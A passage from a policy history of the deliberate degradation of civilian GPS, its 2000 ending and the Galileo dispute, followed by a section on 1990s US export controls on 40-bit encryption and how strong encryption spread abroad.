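| Unintended clock and orbit errors | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Receiver noise | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Typical range error | 25.3 | 8.1 |
| 95% horizontal error | 101.2 | 32.5 |

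The typical range error is less than the sum of its parts because independent errors partly cancel. Engineers combine them by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root, so the largest error has the most effect on the total. Eliminating the delay in the upper atmosphere, the largest natural error, would have improved the civilian result only from 101 metres to 97, so there was little reason to improve anything else about civilian GPS while the degradation continued. Without the degradation, receivers often did better than the table suggests, and some recent measurements had come within 5 to 10 metres.

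### The Gulf War suspension

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, less than five months after the degradation began. American troops were going to a desert with few roads or landmarks, and they had only 550 portable military receivers available, according to *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026). The Pentagon hurriedly bought about 10,000 civilian receivers from Trimble Navigation and 3,000 from Magellan Systems. Some soldiers reportedly asked their parents to post them receivers. Pace and colleagues write that nearly 90 percent of the GPS receivers used in the war were commercial models.

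These receivers had no keys, so the degradation now affected the troops it was supposed to protect. According to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, the United States set the degradation to zero in September 1990 and restored it on 1 July 1991. If those dates are right, the soldiers' commercial receivers had full accuracy by the time the fighting started in January 1991. Porteous and Kaplan write that the degradation affected these receivers, which may be true of the first ones to arrive.

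The United States suspended the degradation again in 1994, at the start of its occupation of Haiti, and for the same reason. Both times, it gave up a wartime protection just as it was sending troops into a country where they might have to fight. The Iraqi army could have used the more accurate signal too. The risk was probably worth taking, since, according to Pace and colleagues, only a few countries could fully exploit GPS, and nearly all of them were American allies. But the suspensions also show that Selective Availability could protect American forces only if they had enough military receivers, which they lacked in 1990.

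The Gulf War also publicized GPS very effectively. Trimble, which had sold mostly to the Pentagon, made most of its sales to other customers after the war. By 1995 civilian receivers outnumbered military ones by more than ten to one.

### How differential GPS removed the error

Two receivers close to each other get almost the same error from a given satellite. In differential GPS, one receiver is at a known location, so it can measure the error and send a correction to the other.

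1. An operator sets up a receiver, the reference station, at a point whose position surveyors have measured precisely.
2. The station calculates how far away each satellite should be and compares this with the distance it measures.
3. It broadcasts the difference for each satellite by radio.
4. A receiver nearby subtracts these differences from its own measurements, then calculates its position in the usual way.

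Suppose Selective Availability has set a satellite's clock 100 nanoseconds slow, which makes the satellite seem 30 metres farther away than it is. A ship is 40 kilometres from a reference station. This example ignores errors in the receivers' own clocks.

| | Reference station (metres) | Ship (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| True distance to satellite | 21,000,000 | 21,010,000 |
| Error from the satellite's clock | +30 | +30 |
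| Receiver's own error | 0 | +2 |
| Measured distance | 21,000,030 | 21,010,032 |
| Correction | Broadcasts −30 | Applies −30 |
| Corrected distance | – | 21,010,002 |

The 30-metre error disappears, although nobody on the ship knows its cause or the true distance. The 2-metre error remains because it arose only in the ship's receiver.

Errors from falsified orbit data cancel almost as well. If the broadcast puts a satellite 100 metres from its real position, two receivers 100 kilometres apart get errors that differ by at most about half a metre. The difference grows with distance, so corrections from a single station become less useful farther away. Beyond about 500 or 600 kilometres, the two receivers may not be able to use the same satellites.

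Corrections also go out of date. The National Research Council calculated how often a station would have to send new ones to keep the error from outdated corrections below 0.2 metres. With Selective Availability on, the clock error typically accelerated at 0.004 metres per second squared. Setting 0.2 = ½ × 0.004 × *t*² gives *t* = 10 seconds. With Selective Availability off, a correction would last about 22 minutes. The degradation therefore made differential GPS less convenient, since users needed a constant radio link, but even a larger deliberate error would not have stopped it from working.

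Differential GPS was accurate to within a few metres by most published estimates, which was better than ordinary GPS without degradation. Surveyors could get within centimetres by measuring the radio wave as well as the code it carried.

### Who supplied the corrections

In 1989 the Coast Guard modified a radio beacon for ships at Montauk Point, New York, to broadcast GPS corrections. It began the first continuous public service there on 15 August 1990, according to the shipping news site MarineLink, less than five months after the Pentagon had started adding the error. The Coast Guard then began building a network of beacons around the American coast, due for completion in 1996, that would give positions accurate to 10 metres or better. Ships entering a harbour needed accuracy of 8 to 20 metres, which civilian GPS alone could not guarantee.

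Private companies also sold corrections. The National Research Council found that commercial and government services routinely provided accuracy close to 1 metre in the United States and most of the populated parts of the world. On top of any fee, users needed a receiver that could use corrections, which cost several hundred dollars more than an ordinary one. A foreign air force could easily afford this, though it was a real burden for a small boat owner.

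The most expensive project belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which planned to collect measurements from 24 ground stations and send corrections to aircraft by satellite. It awarded a $475 million development contract in 1995. As Porteous and Kaplan point out, the Transportation Department was spending federal money to remove an error that the Defense Department was deliberately adding. (The FAA and the Coast Guard both belonged to the Transportation Department at the time.)

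Selective Availability was responsible for only part of the $475 million. Pilots need to know promptly when a satellite is giving bad data, and GPS alone could not warn them reliably enough. The National Research Council concluded that the FAA would have needed an additional system even without Selective Availability. But Selective Availability made that system more complicated and expensive, and other users, such as ambulance services, were paying for corrections that many of them would not otherwise have needed.

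The beacons also created a military problem. At night, their signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and travel much farther than by day. Pace and colleagues simulated 13 stations in Northeast Asia and found that they could cover a large area, extending beyond the countries that operated them. An army could therefore use corrections from a neutral neighbour's beacons. The United States would have been reluctant to bomb or jam these beacons, because civilian ships relied on them for safety.

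### The 1995 reviews

Congress asked the National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration to examine the future of GPS, and the White House commissioned the RAND study. All three organizations published their conclusions in 1995.

The Pentagon defended Selective Availability on the grounds that it limited an enemy to an accuracy of 100 metres, while American forces had 21. Without it, the enemy would have had about 30. Defence officials accepted that differential GPS existed, but thought adversaries were more likely to use the plain civilian signal because it took less effort and skill. If an enemy set up reference stations, American forces could find and destroy them, or jam their broadcasts.

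The National Research Council's committee replied that anyone who could operate GPS-guided weapons could also use differential GPS. A reference station was small, took less than an hour to install and could transmit in short, weak bursts that were hard to detect. Russia was also completing its own satellite navigation system, GLONASS, whose open signal was about as accurate as undegraded GPS. The committee concluded that Selective Availability would soon be useless against precision attacks.

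This seems right about a well-organised state, but less certain about a poorer or less competent enemy. The committee argued only that the Pentagon should prepare for adversaries to use differential GPS, and did not show that any were already doing so. Pace and colleagues agreed that the stations would be difficult to hunt down, but thought that jamming them would be fairly simple.

RAND's analysis of missiles gives a better idea of what Selective Availability protected. A cruise missile with 125 kilograms of explosive would probably miss a small target such as a wooden building if it used the degraded signal, and probably destroy it if it used the undegraded one. RAND assumed that the attacker knew the target's position to within about 5 metres. Against a small but sturdy industrial building, the attacker needed differential GPS with either signal. (The study is not quite consistent here,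 as its summary says Selective Availability had more effect against hard targets than soft ones.) The degraded signal was accurate enough for attacking a port or airfield, and a missile carrying nuclear, chemical or biological weapons could be effective even if it landed hundreds of metres away. GPS could make a Scud, a crude ballistic missile, 20 to 25 percent more accurate, but the degraded signal provided most of that gain.

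So Selective Availability protected a fairly narrow set of targets, and only from enemies who had not set up or bought differential GPS.

All three reviews said the military should rely more on regional denial, which meant jamming civilian GPS around a battlefield while leaving it intact elsewhere. The jamming would also make nearby differential corrections useless. But American military receivers normally used the civilian code to find the encrypted one, so jamming could leave American troops without GPS too. They needed receivers that could lock on to the encrypted code directly. The National Research Council believed that the technology existed and that the armed forces could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years.

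The reviewers disagreed about how soon to turn off Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS. *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a joint summary by the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council, recommended setting the degradation to zero immediately, allowing the president or the defence secretary to restore it for three years, and then abandoning it. The chairmen wrote that the Pentagon had been inclined to use Selective Availability "as a crutch". RAND advised against turning it off until the government had consulted other countries and demonstrated that it could block GPS and differential corrections by other means.

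Part of the disagreement was about how much the degradation harmed civilians. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton forecast for the National Research Council that sales of GPS equipment between 1994 and 2004 would total $42 billion with Selective Availability and $64 billion without it. Pace and colleagues doubted that the effect was clear, because customers cared more about falling prices than about accuracy. They also thought that foreign governments worried less about the degradation than about the Pentagon's control of GPS. The forecast deserves some scepticism, since the market was new and growing quickly even with the degradation. But if serious adversaries could get round Selective Availability, even modest harm to civilians was hard to justify, so the case for ending it did not depend on the extra $22 billion in sales.

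RAND had a better argument about timing. Once civilians depended on the full accuracy, a president might find it politically difficult to take it away again, even in a war. The government had done so in July 1991, but there were far fewer civilian users then. However, the Pentagon had little reason to hurry if the government was going to wait for it to develop an alternative.

A provision in the *Defense Authorization Conference Report* barred the Pentagon from using Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless it gave Congress a plan that included ways of denying GPS to hostile forces. In 1996, President Clinton announced that he intended to end Selective Availability within ten years.

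## Why the United States stopped degrading GPS, 1996 to 2007

Clinton's directive of March 1996 gave the Defense Department up to ten years to prepare for the end of Selective Availability. Preparations took four years, and by then the department itself was recommending the change.

### What the departments got in 1996

In the mid-1990s the prospect of better accuracy for civilians caused the Pentagon "great concern", according to the Clinton Presidential Library's *Presidential Decision Directive, National Science and Technology Council 6*. But GPS was already becoming a large business. In 1992 Japanese firms were installing 35,000 receivers a month in cars.

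The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) promised to end the degradation within a decade, while giving the armed forces time and money to prepare. The Defense Department had to develop ways of stopping hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilian use. The Transportation Department would take charge of civilian matters and work with the Commerce and State Departments to promote GPS abroad. From 2000 the president would decide each year whether to continue the degradation. Receiver manufacturers were pleased, and their trade council told FlightGlobal that foreign customers could now make "confident investment decisions".

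Congress wanted much the same and had already threatened to ban Selective Availability unless the Pentagon planned an alternative. In November 1997 it passed a law, now in the United States Code as *Global Positioning System* (2010), that required the Pentagon to find ways of denying GPS to enemies "in a particular area" without affecting civilian use elsewhere. The next year it called an improved GPS an urgent national security priority and authorised $44 million to start work.

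The Pentagon also wanted a new military signal. Porteous and Kaplan describe a 1997 agreement under which the Transportation Department would pay for a second civilian signal while the Pentagon looked into an improved signal of its own. The civilian code would not be broadcast on the second frequency until the new military capability was working. They argue that the Pentagon used the popularity of civilian GPS to win money for modernization while defence budgets were flat or falling.

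The later budgets fit this argument. Congress twice refused the Transportation Department's request for GPS money, so the administration moved the whole programme into the defence budget. The government's *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A* says the 2001 budget proposed about $2.7 billion for GPS over five years, an increase of $800 million. The purely civilian costs, for a third civilian signal, came to less than $100 million. The Pentagon had less to lose from giving up Selective Availability than it had in 1995, though this does not prove that it did so in return for the money.

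### The decision of April 2000

In December 1998 Arthur Money, an assistant defence secretary, asked the Joint Staff to plan for the end of the degradation. Working groups from the four armed services and the intelligence agencies spent 14 months on the plan and, in February 2000, recommended setting the deliberate error to zero. The board that managed GPS, chaired jointly by the Defense and Transportation departments, considered the recommendation in March. Money said at the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) that the intelligence agencies agreed the change would have little effect on national security.

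Defense Secretary William Cohen sent his recommendation to the White House on 26 April. Most of his memo is still secret, but Clinton's national security and science advisers quoted it in their own memo to the president (Clinton Presidential Library, 2026). Cohen concluded that Selective Availability had "minimal military utility" and that the economic and international benefits of better civilian GPS far outweighed it. He saw little risk of adversaries exploiting GPS, and said the Pentagon could block the signal regionally if a threat emerged.

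Clinton signed the order on 28 April. It required the Pentagon to end the degradation at some time between midnight and 10 a.m. Greenwich time on 2 May, to keep encrypting the military code, and to do nothing that would prevent it from resuming the degradation. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) puts the switch-off at a few minutes after midnight on 2 May, Washington time. Ordinary receivers, which had been accurate to 100 metres, became accurate to between 10 and 20 metres without modification.

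Hans Binnendijk, who joined the National Security Council staff in 1999, recalled a larger role for the White House. His 2009 interview appears in *The Un-Dithering* (2020), published by ADST, an American oral history archive for diplomats. He said that the Pentagon had intended to keep degrading GPS for at least another five years, but that James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, persuaded him of the system's civilian potential, and that the White House then asked the Pentagon to find another way to protect its interests. But Money had commissioned the Joint Staff's work before Binnendijk arrived. Perhaps the White House sped up a review that was already under way, since the decision came before the Pentagon's annual recommendation was due in October 2000.

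### Four explanations

Officials and commentators offered four reasons for ending the degradation. Most of them were not new in 2000.

| Reason | Position in 1996 | Position by April 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections had made the degradation weak | The Coast Guard and private firms already supplied them | More users had them |
| Civilians were paying for it | Industry and the 1995 reviews had already complained | More than 4 million users and a market worth about $8 billion |
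| The military could deny the signal regionally | The Pentagon had promised to develop the capability | The Pentagon had finished its decisive test by February |
| Europe was planning a rival | Early studies | Design contracts signed |

Ending the degradation helped civilians. While the signal was degraded, a car's navigation system could be wrong by a block or two, or show the car on the wrong one of two parallel roads. In 1999 cargo pilots testing a system for tracking nearby aircraft could not tell whether another plane was on the runway or waiting beside it, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000). Correction systems were still needed after the degradation ended. The FAA warned that GPS alone was not accurate enough for precision landings, and the Transportation Department expected to spend $100 million to $120 million on correction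 systems that year.

The market forecast is weaker evidence. *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), a White House fact sheet, predicted that sales would double from $8 billion to more than $16 billion in three years. But at the press briefing, a Commerce Department official said that the market was already doubling every two or three years, even with the signal degraded. Earlier forecasts had also been badly wrong, including one from the early 1990s that the American industry would grow to as much as $60 billion by 2000.

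The government's Q&A named the spread of corrections as a second factor, after regional denial. An early draft of the memo to Clinton also seems to have mentioned that users had other ways of getting very precise positions, but the final version left this out. National Security Council staff gave a different reason for considering the risk acceptable, saying that enemy weapons using GPS "have not materialized as expected". This meant that adversaries were using GPS less than the Pentagon had feared, whether or not they could correct the error. The degradation may have discouraged them. The staff admitted that ending it carried some risk.

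Many people at the time suspected the real purpose was to stop Galileo, a satellite navigation system that the European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) had proposed in February 1999. At the briefing, the Commerce official said foreign systems were "not really a driver". The advisers had been more candid in their memo to Clinton three days earlier, writing, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." They added that a decision now might influence the Europeans while they were still making up their minds. Even so, Binnendijk called Galileo a secondary reason and the commercial one "by far the biggest". Money's review also began two months before the Commission proposed Galileo, although Europeans had been discussing the idea since at least January 1998.

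The civilian and commercial benefits are the best-supported reason for wanting the change. Cohen and Binnendijk both gave these benefits the most weight, and the 1996 directive was meant to achieve them. But they do not explain why the change came in 2000, since the Pentagon had heard the same arguments in 1995 and kept degrading the signal. According to Money, the timing depended on proving that the military could deny the signal to an enemy. He had an interest in making the decision look like the Pentagon's own, but his account is consistent with the fact that both the directive and Congress had asked for this capability years before. Galileo probably explains some of the hurry in the last few months before the change.

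### How regional denial works

Money refused to say how the Pentagon would block GPS in one area without blocking it elsewhere, but Binnendijk described jamming the signal with "a fairly small and simple device".

Jamming GPS takes little power because the satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away. By the time their signal reaches the ground, an ordinary antenna picks up only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A jammer sends out noise on the same frequency from much closer. If nothing stands in the way, the power that reaches a simple antenna is

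*P*ᵣ = *P*ₜ × (*λ* / 4π*d*)²

where *P*ₜ is the jammer's power, *d* is the distance and *λ* is the wavelength, 0.19 metres for the civilian signal. At 10 kilometres, a one-watt jammer delivers about 2.3 × 10⁻¹² watts, or 23,000 times the power of the satellite signal. At 100 kilometres it delivers 230 times. A receiver can find a signal beneath noise some hundreds of times stronger, because it knows the code it is looking for. So this jammer would defeat an ordinary receiver at 10 kilometres but perhaps not at 100. On the ground, hills and the curve of the Earth would usually reduce its range further.

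Local jamming suited the military better than Selective Availability did. An enemy inside the jammed area would get no position, even with corrections, while civilians outside it would notice nothing. When a reporter asked about a war in Kosovo, Money replied that people in Berlin, Frankfurt or Athens would not have a problem. Jamming would also last only as long as the fighting, whereas Selective Availability had affected every civilian user in peacetime too.

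American troops inside the area were harder to protect from the jamming, because the civilian code and the encrypted military code have the same central frequency, and noise that blocks one can interfere with the other. Porteous and Kaplan write that the military code could withstand about ten times as much jamming as the civilian code, but that it might still fail near a powerful jammer. The Pentagon therefore developed a new military signal, the M-code, which puts most of its power on either side of the central frequency. American forces could then jam the civilian signal and keep using the M-code.

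Introducing the M-code took far longer than ending the degradation because it needed new satellites, receivers and control software. The software programme alone had reached a cost of $6.3 billion when the Space Force cancelled it in April 2026. In 2011 Congress told the Pentagon to stop buying receivers without the M-code after fiscal year 2017, but allowed exceptions if suitable M-code receivers were not available. So in 2000 the Pentagon had shown that it could jam GPS, but it was far from being able to do so without any risk to its own troops. This gap was probably acceptable because few enemy weapons relied on GPS.

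### Free GPS as an advantage

The United States also gained from other countries' reliance on GPS. American companies led the market for receivers, and foreign governments had less reason to pay for their own satellites if a good signal was free. The 1996 directive had made it official policy to promote GPS as an international standard. In its fact sheet, the White House credited GPS's dominance to free access to the signal and to the technical specification needed to build a receiver. The government had considered charging for the signal but decided that the jobs and new technology were worth more than the fees.

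The armed forces also benefited from this. Congress found in 1997 that civilian demand had helped make GPS equipment cheaper and more capable for military users. The military may also have benefited in a way the officials did not spell out, because a foreign army that relies on GPS alone is easier to disrupt by jamming than one with a backup system.

A White House fact sheet is not an impartial source on American policy, but the European Commission, which was planning a competing system called Galileo, described the same effect. It wrote in 1999 that as long as basic GPS was free, Europe would need public money to develop Galileo. It hoped that private investors would share the cost, and suggested raising revenue through a levy on receivers and charges for a more reliable service. Free GPS made Galileo much harder to run as a business, but did not prevent it. The partnership with private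 investors collapsed in 2007, and the European Union paid for the satellites itself.

### Galileo and the quarrel over its signals

The Commission had three main objections to relying on GPS. Europe would have no control over a system that the safety of its transport depended on. The United States might change the service or start charging for it once Europe had no alternative. And European companies would struggle to compete in a market that might be worth €40 billion by 2005. The Commission had asked whether the United States would share control of GPS, and the United States had said no. The Commission estimated that Galileo would cost €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion.

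A more accurate civilian signal did not address any of these objections. The European Space Agency (1999) had signed a contract for its part of Galileo's design work in December 1999, and Europe continued with the project after the degradation ended. In March 2002 the Commission was still warning against dependence on the American "monopoly", according to Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002). The Commission called GPS less advanced and less reliable, presumably compared with Galileo, which did not yet have a satellite. European transport ministers approved the development of Galileo later that month.

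By then the United States had a more specific complaint, that Europe's planned encrypted Galileo signal for governments would overlap with the M-code. If an enemy got access to the Galileo signal, American forces could not jam it without also jamming their own signal. In December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to object. Some Europeans thought the overlap was an advantage because it would stop the United States from jamming Galileo whenever it liked.

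The United States and Europe signed an agreement in June 2004. Europe accepted signal designs that kept Galileo apart from the M-code, and both sides agreed on a common design for a civilian signal, so that civilians with cheap receivers could use the satellites of both systems. The United States had failed to dissuade Europe from building Galileo, but it had protected its ability to jam Galileo without jamming the M-code. The Pentagon valued that ability more than a 100-metre error that enemies could correct.

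Galileo also took much longer than planned. According to SpaceNews, the Commission reported in February 2004 that the development phase was on schedule to end in 2005. The first public services did not begin until December 2016. Until then, GPS remained the system most of the world used.

### Whether the degradation created the rivals

Europe went ahead with Galileo after the United States stopped degrading GPS in May 2000, so the degradation was not its only reason for wanting the system. It may still have contributed. By 2000 European officials and companies had already put years of work into Galileo, and large programmes are hard to stop. Selective Availability, as the degradation was called, had also given them a visible example of what American control meant. Lopez, reporting on the 1995 joint review for Congress, quotes its warning that the policy "sustains foreign doubts" about the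 American commitment to GPS as a global utility. Pace and colleagues had warned that the United States could lose the economic and diplomatic benefits of GPS if it became an unreliable steward.

The degradation probably strengthened the case for Galileo without being essential to it. Europe objected to depending on a foreign military system, and would have done so even if the United States had never degraded the signal.

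The link is even weaker for BeiDou, China's system. China started the programme in 1994 and launched its first two satellites in late 2000, so it must have built most of the hardware before Clinton's announcement. The programme was already two years old in 1996, when, according to a popular story, China decided it needed BeiDou after losing GPS during missile tests near Taiwan. China joined Galileo in 2003 and promised €200 million, but concentrated on its own system after disagreements about its role in Galileo. BeiDou covered the Asia-Pacific region by the end of 2012 and the whole world by 2020. Ending Selective Availability could not have removed the main risk for a government that might one day fight the United States, because American forces could still jam GPS or change the signal.

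### The Kargil story

Indian newspapers have often reported that the United States refused India GPS data during the Kargil war of 1999, when Indian troops were fighting to retake mountain positions from Pakistani forces. In this account, the refusal persuaded India to build its own navigation satellites.

The story is poorly sourced. The usual versions cite no document and leave out which Indian official made the request and which American refused it. The story also makes little technical sense. An Indian soldier with a civilian receiver could use the degraded signal, like anyone else, without asking Washington. Selective Availability was a worldwide setting and could not apply to one region, according to the government's list of frequently asked questions. Jamming could have blocked GPS around Kargil, but only from equipment within range, and the Pentagon did not finish testing regional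 denial until the following year.

India may have asked for something else, such as the encrypted military signal, maps or satellite images, but without a document or a named witness, this is also a guess. Washington shared the military signal with few others, so a refusal would have been unsurprising. Washington would then have been declining to share a better service, which is different from cutting India off.

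India approved its regional navigation system, now called NavIC, in 2006, seven years after the Kargil war. The war may well have influenced the decision, because fear of being denied GPS can be as good a reason to build satellites as an actual denial. But the story is not good evidence that the United States denied GPS to India.

### Removing the option in 2007

Clinton's order had left the satellites capable of Selective Availability. His advisers told him that removing the capability would be expensive and that it might be useful if an unexpected threat emerged quickly. Industry groups objected. Aviation Today reported that the makers of correction systems still had to include software for handling the deliberate error, and that it was unclear how they could test it properly when no satellite was broadcasting the error.

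The government never used the option. Six days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, it announced that the degradation was still off and that it did not intend to resume it. It gave a similar assurance in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began. By then, taking full accuracy away from civilians would have been politically difficult, as Pace and colleagues had predicted, and there was little military reason to try.

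Even so, the Air Force planned to include the feature in GPS III, the next generation of satellites. A new government advisory board warned that this was causing international mistrust, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*. In September 2007 President Bush accepted the Pentagon's recommendation to buy the new satellites without it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) said this would remove "a source of uncertainty" that had worried civilian users worldwide.

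The change did not make GPS more accurate, and the United States could still jam the signal in a war. Giving up the ability to degrade GPS would have sent a stronger message to the Europeans in 2000, when the White House was trying to persuade them not to build Galileo. By the time the United States gave it up in September 2007, the first Galileo test satellite had been in orbit for 21 months.

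## Weakened encryption for export, 1990 to 2000

American software companies could not strengthen the weak encryption they had sold abroad in the 1990s by sending a command, because it ran on customers' own computers. Some of it was still in use 15 years after the government relaxed the rules. By contrast, the Air Force could stop degrading GPS with a command because it still ran the satellites.

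### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Signals intelligence, the interception of other people's communications, is of limited use if those communications can't be read. During the Second World War, American codebreakers read Japanese naval messages and discovered the plan to attack Midway Island, where the Japanese fleet then suffered a crucial defeat. Many observers believe that signals intelligence shortened the war by at least a year (Best 1998, *The Encryption Debate*). In 1952 the US government gave this work to the new National Security Agency (NSA).

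For decades, the main users of encryption were armies, diplomats and spies, so it made some sense to put it on the US Munitions List with tanks and missiles. The listing gave officials far more freedom than they had over supercomputers. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the State Department could take as long as it liked over a munitions licence and refuse it on very general grounds. Exporters could not challenge the decision in court. Officials could also ignore whether similar products were available abroad, which the Commerce Department had to consider for dual-use goods.

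The controls had exceptions. Banks could get strong encryption for money transfers, because the security agencies agreed that the world's financial system needed protection. American companies could usually get licences to use strong encryption in their foreign offices. But until February 1996, an American who took a laptop with strong encryption on a business trip abroad needed a temporary export licence.

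No law limited the encryption that Americans could buy at home.

### The 40-bit compromise

By the early 1990s, software companies wanted to include encryption in ordinary programs. In 1992 their trade association reached an agreement with the government on mass-market programs that used one of two approved ciphers with a key of only 40 bits. The State Department would transfer responsibility for the export of such a program to the Commerce Department, and the company could then export it after a single review. People came to call encryption of this kind "export-grade".

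The National Research Council's committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit key limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Many people outside the government assumed that the NSA would approve only encryption it could easily break.

Netscape, which made the most popular web browser, offered two versions. The boxed version, sold in the United States and Canada, had keys of up to 128 bits. The version on the internet had 40-bit keys because people in other countries could download it. Downloading was so much easier than going to a shop that far more Americans used the weak version than the strong one. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with 40-bit encryption worldwide. American customers could replace it with stronger encryption, but the committee expected many would not bother.

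Writing a second version of a program was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting two versions cost much more. American technology companies also made about half their sales abroad, so they had good reason to sell the weak version everywhere. The export rules therefore made Americans less secure too, although no law required companies to sell the weak version at home. The FBI told the committee that the controls might have slowed the spread of encryption in the United States. This presumably suited the FBI, whose director asked Congress in 1997 to require that investigators be able to read messages encrypted with domestic products as well.

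Nobody knew how much business American companies were losing. The National Research Council estimated the affected market at between a few hundred million dollars a year and many tens of billions. In one clear case, an American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China. The State Department delayed the licence because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

### What a 40-bit key protects

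A key is a string of ones and zeros, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. For 40 bits this is

2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

or about 1.1 trillion. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try one key after another until the message makes sense, which on average takes half the possible keys. Each added bit doubles the work.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit key that protected a Netscape order form filled in with an invented name and address. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers for eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer.

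On 28 January 1997 the software company RSA Data Security offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a 40-bit key. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (1997) that he had done it in just under three and a half hours. The hidden message read: "This is why you should use a longer key." Goldberg used about 250 of the university's idle workstations, which together tried 100 billion keys an hour. He found the key after trying about a third of the possible keys. At that rate, the average search would have taken five and a half hours.

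The US government's standard cipher for unclassified data had a 56-bit key, which takes 65,536 times as much work to break as a 40-bit key. In July 1998 a custom-built machine costing less than $250,000 broke one such key in 56 hours, trying 88 billion keys a second, according to CBS News' *Secret Code Quickly Cracked*. The table shows how long it would take to try every key at each of these speeds.

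| Key length | Possible keys | Goldberg's workstations (1997) | Custom machine (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 82 years | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 21,000 years | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 4 × 10²³ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

An intelligence agency that wants to read a lot of traffic has to break many keys. A machine as fast as the one from 1998 could find about 14,000 40-bit keys a day, but only one 56-bit key every five days. So 56-bit encryption could be a serious obstacle for the NSA even if it was too weak for a bank.

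### How strong encryption spread anyway

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. It soon offered 128-bit keys. Zimmermann told people not to download it outside the United States, but somebody else posted it to an internet discussion group, and copies quickly went abroad. In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether he had broken the export laws. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

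The investigation made the government look foolish to many programmers, since it could not get the program back. The National Research Council was more sympathetic, explaining that a couple of copies of a good encryption program abroad would not threaten national security, but 20 million might, and PGP was becoming popular. The regulations did not mention popularity, so officials could use only the general ban on unlicensed exports against PGP.

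Printed source code was even more awkward to control. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* contained working encryption programs, and American buyers also got a disk with the same code. When an engineer named Philip Karn asked whether he could export them, the State Department allowed the book and refused the disk. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book. The National Research Council replied that typing was at least an extra step, where an adversary might make mistakes. That step might have stopped a careless adversary, but not an organised one. In 1997 PGP's supporters printed its source code as books and exported them legally to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and turned them back into a working program.

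Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the government in February 1995 so that he could publish an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code, without a licence. His lawyers argued that requiring a licence before publication violated his right to free speech. The government argued that it could regulate source code because it makes a computer do something. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code counted as speech under the First Amendment, and in December she struck down the licensing rules as they applied to source code. An appeals panel agreed by two to one in May 1999.

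But Bernstein never won a final victory. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Another federal court had dismissed a similar lawsuit by Karn in March 1996, and the Supreme Court never considered the question. The Bernstein case probably put some pressure on the government, but it did not establish that all export controls on software were unconstitutional.

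Foreigners were also writing their own strong encryption. Two programmers in Australia produced SSLeay, a free set of encryption tools that anyone could build into a web browser or server. Matthew Green (2015) writes in *Attack of the week* that RSA and other American companies ended up hiring foreign developers because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

By March 1996 Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. Critics of the export controls often cited the survey as evidence that encryption was available abroad. But many of the foreign products were poor. A National Research Council committee looked at brochures and manuals for some of them and found a Danish program with a nominal 56-bit key that users had to type as eight characters. If they used only lower-case letters, there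 were about 209 billion possible keys, fewer than with a 40-bit key. The committee had no reason to think that similar American programs were better on average. Most foreign products were also separate programs that only did encryption, so they were less convenient than encryption built into a browser or word processor.

### The government's case

Officials wanted the encryption controls to delay the spread of strong encryption. They never expected to keep it from foreigners for ever, although people who think controls on AI will fail often cite this case. Senior intelligence officials accepted that the NSA would gradually lose some of its ability to read foreign messages. Officials also wanted to know what companies were building. A company that applied for a licence had to explain its product to the government in detail, and sometimes handed over the source code, so the NSA learned much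 more than it would have from a foreign competitor.

William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told Congress in July 1997 that ending the controls at once would "ultimately result in the loss of intelligence". He conceded that anyone could get strong encryption from a foreign company or the internet, but thought few businesses would trust a downloaded program. They would want a product supported by a well-known company, which usually meant an American one. NSA officials thought American products would become the world standard. Best adds a common comparison with telephones. People kept using ordinary ones for sensitive conversations because they were convenient, although more secure systems existed.

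This argument was stronger than the jokes about terrorists who could not type. A determined person could get PGP, but most people used whatever encryption came with their software. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption around the world.

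The amount of intelligence the export controls produced is still secret. Supporters of the controls said that a significant share of the foreign traffic the government intercepted was unencrypted. But few Americans used encryption, even though they could buy it at any strength, so lack of interest must explain some of the unencrypted traffic abroad. The major powers wrote their own ciphers, which the controls could not affect. The controls probably helped the NSA most against smaller governments, companies, and criminal or terrorist groups that relied on commercial software.

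A National Research Council committee accepted the need for intelligence gathering but still recommended that the government change its policy and encourage wide use of encryption, because businesses and ordinary people needed it to protect themselves.

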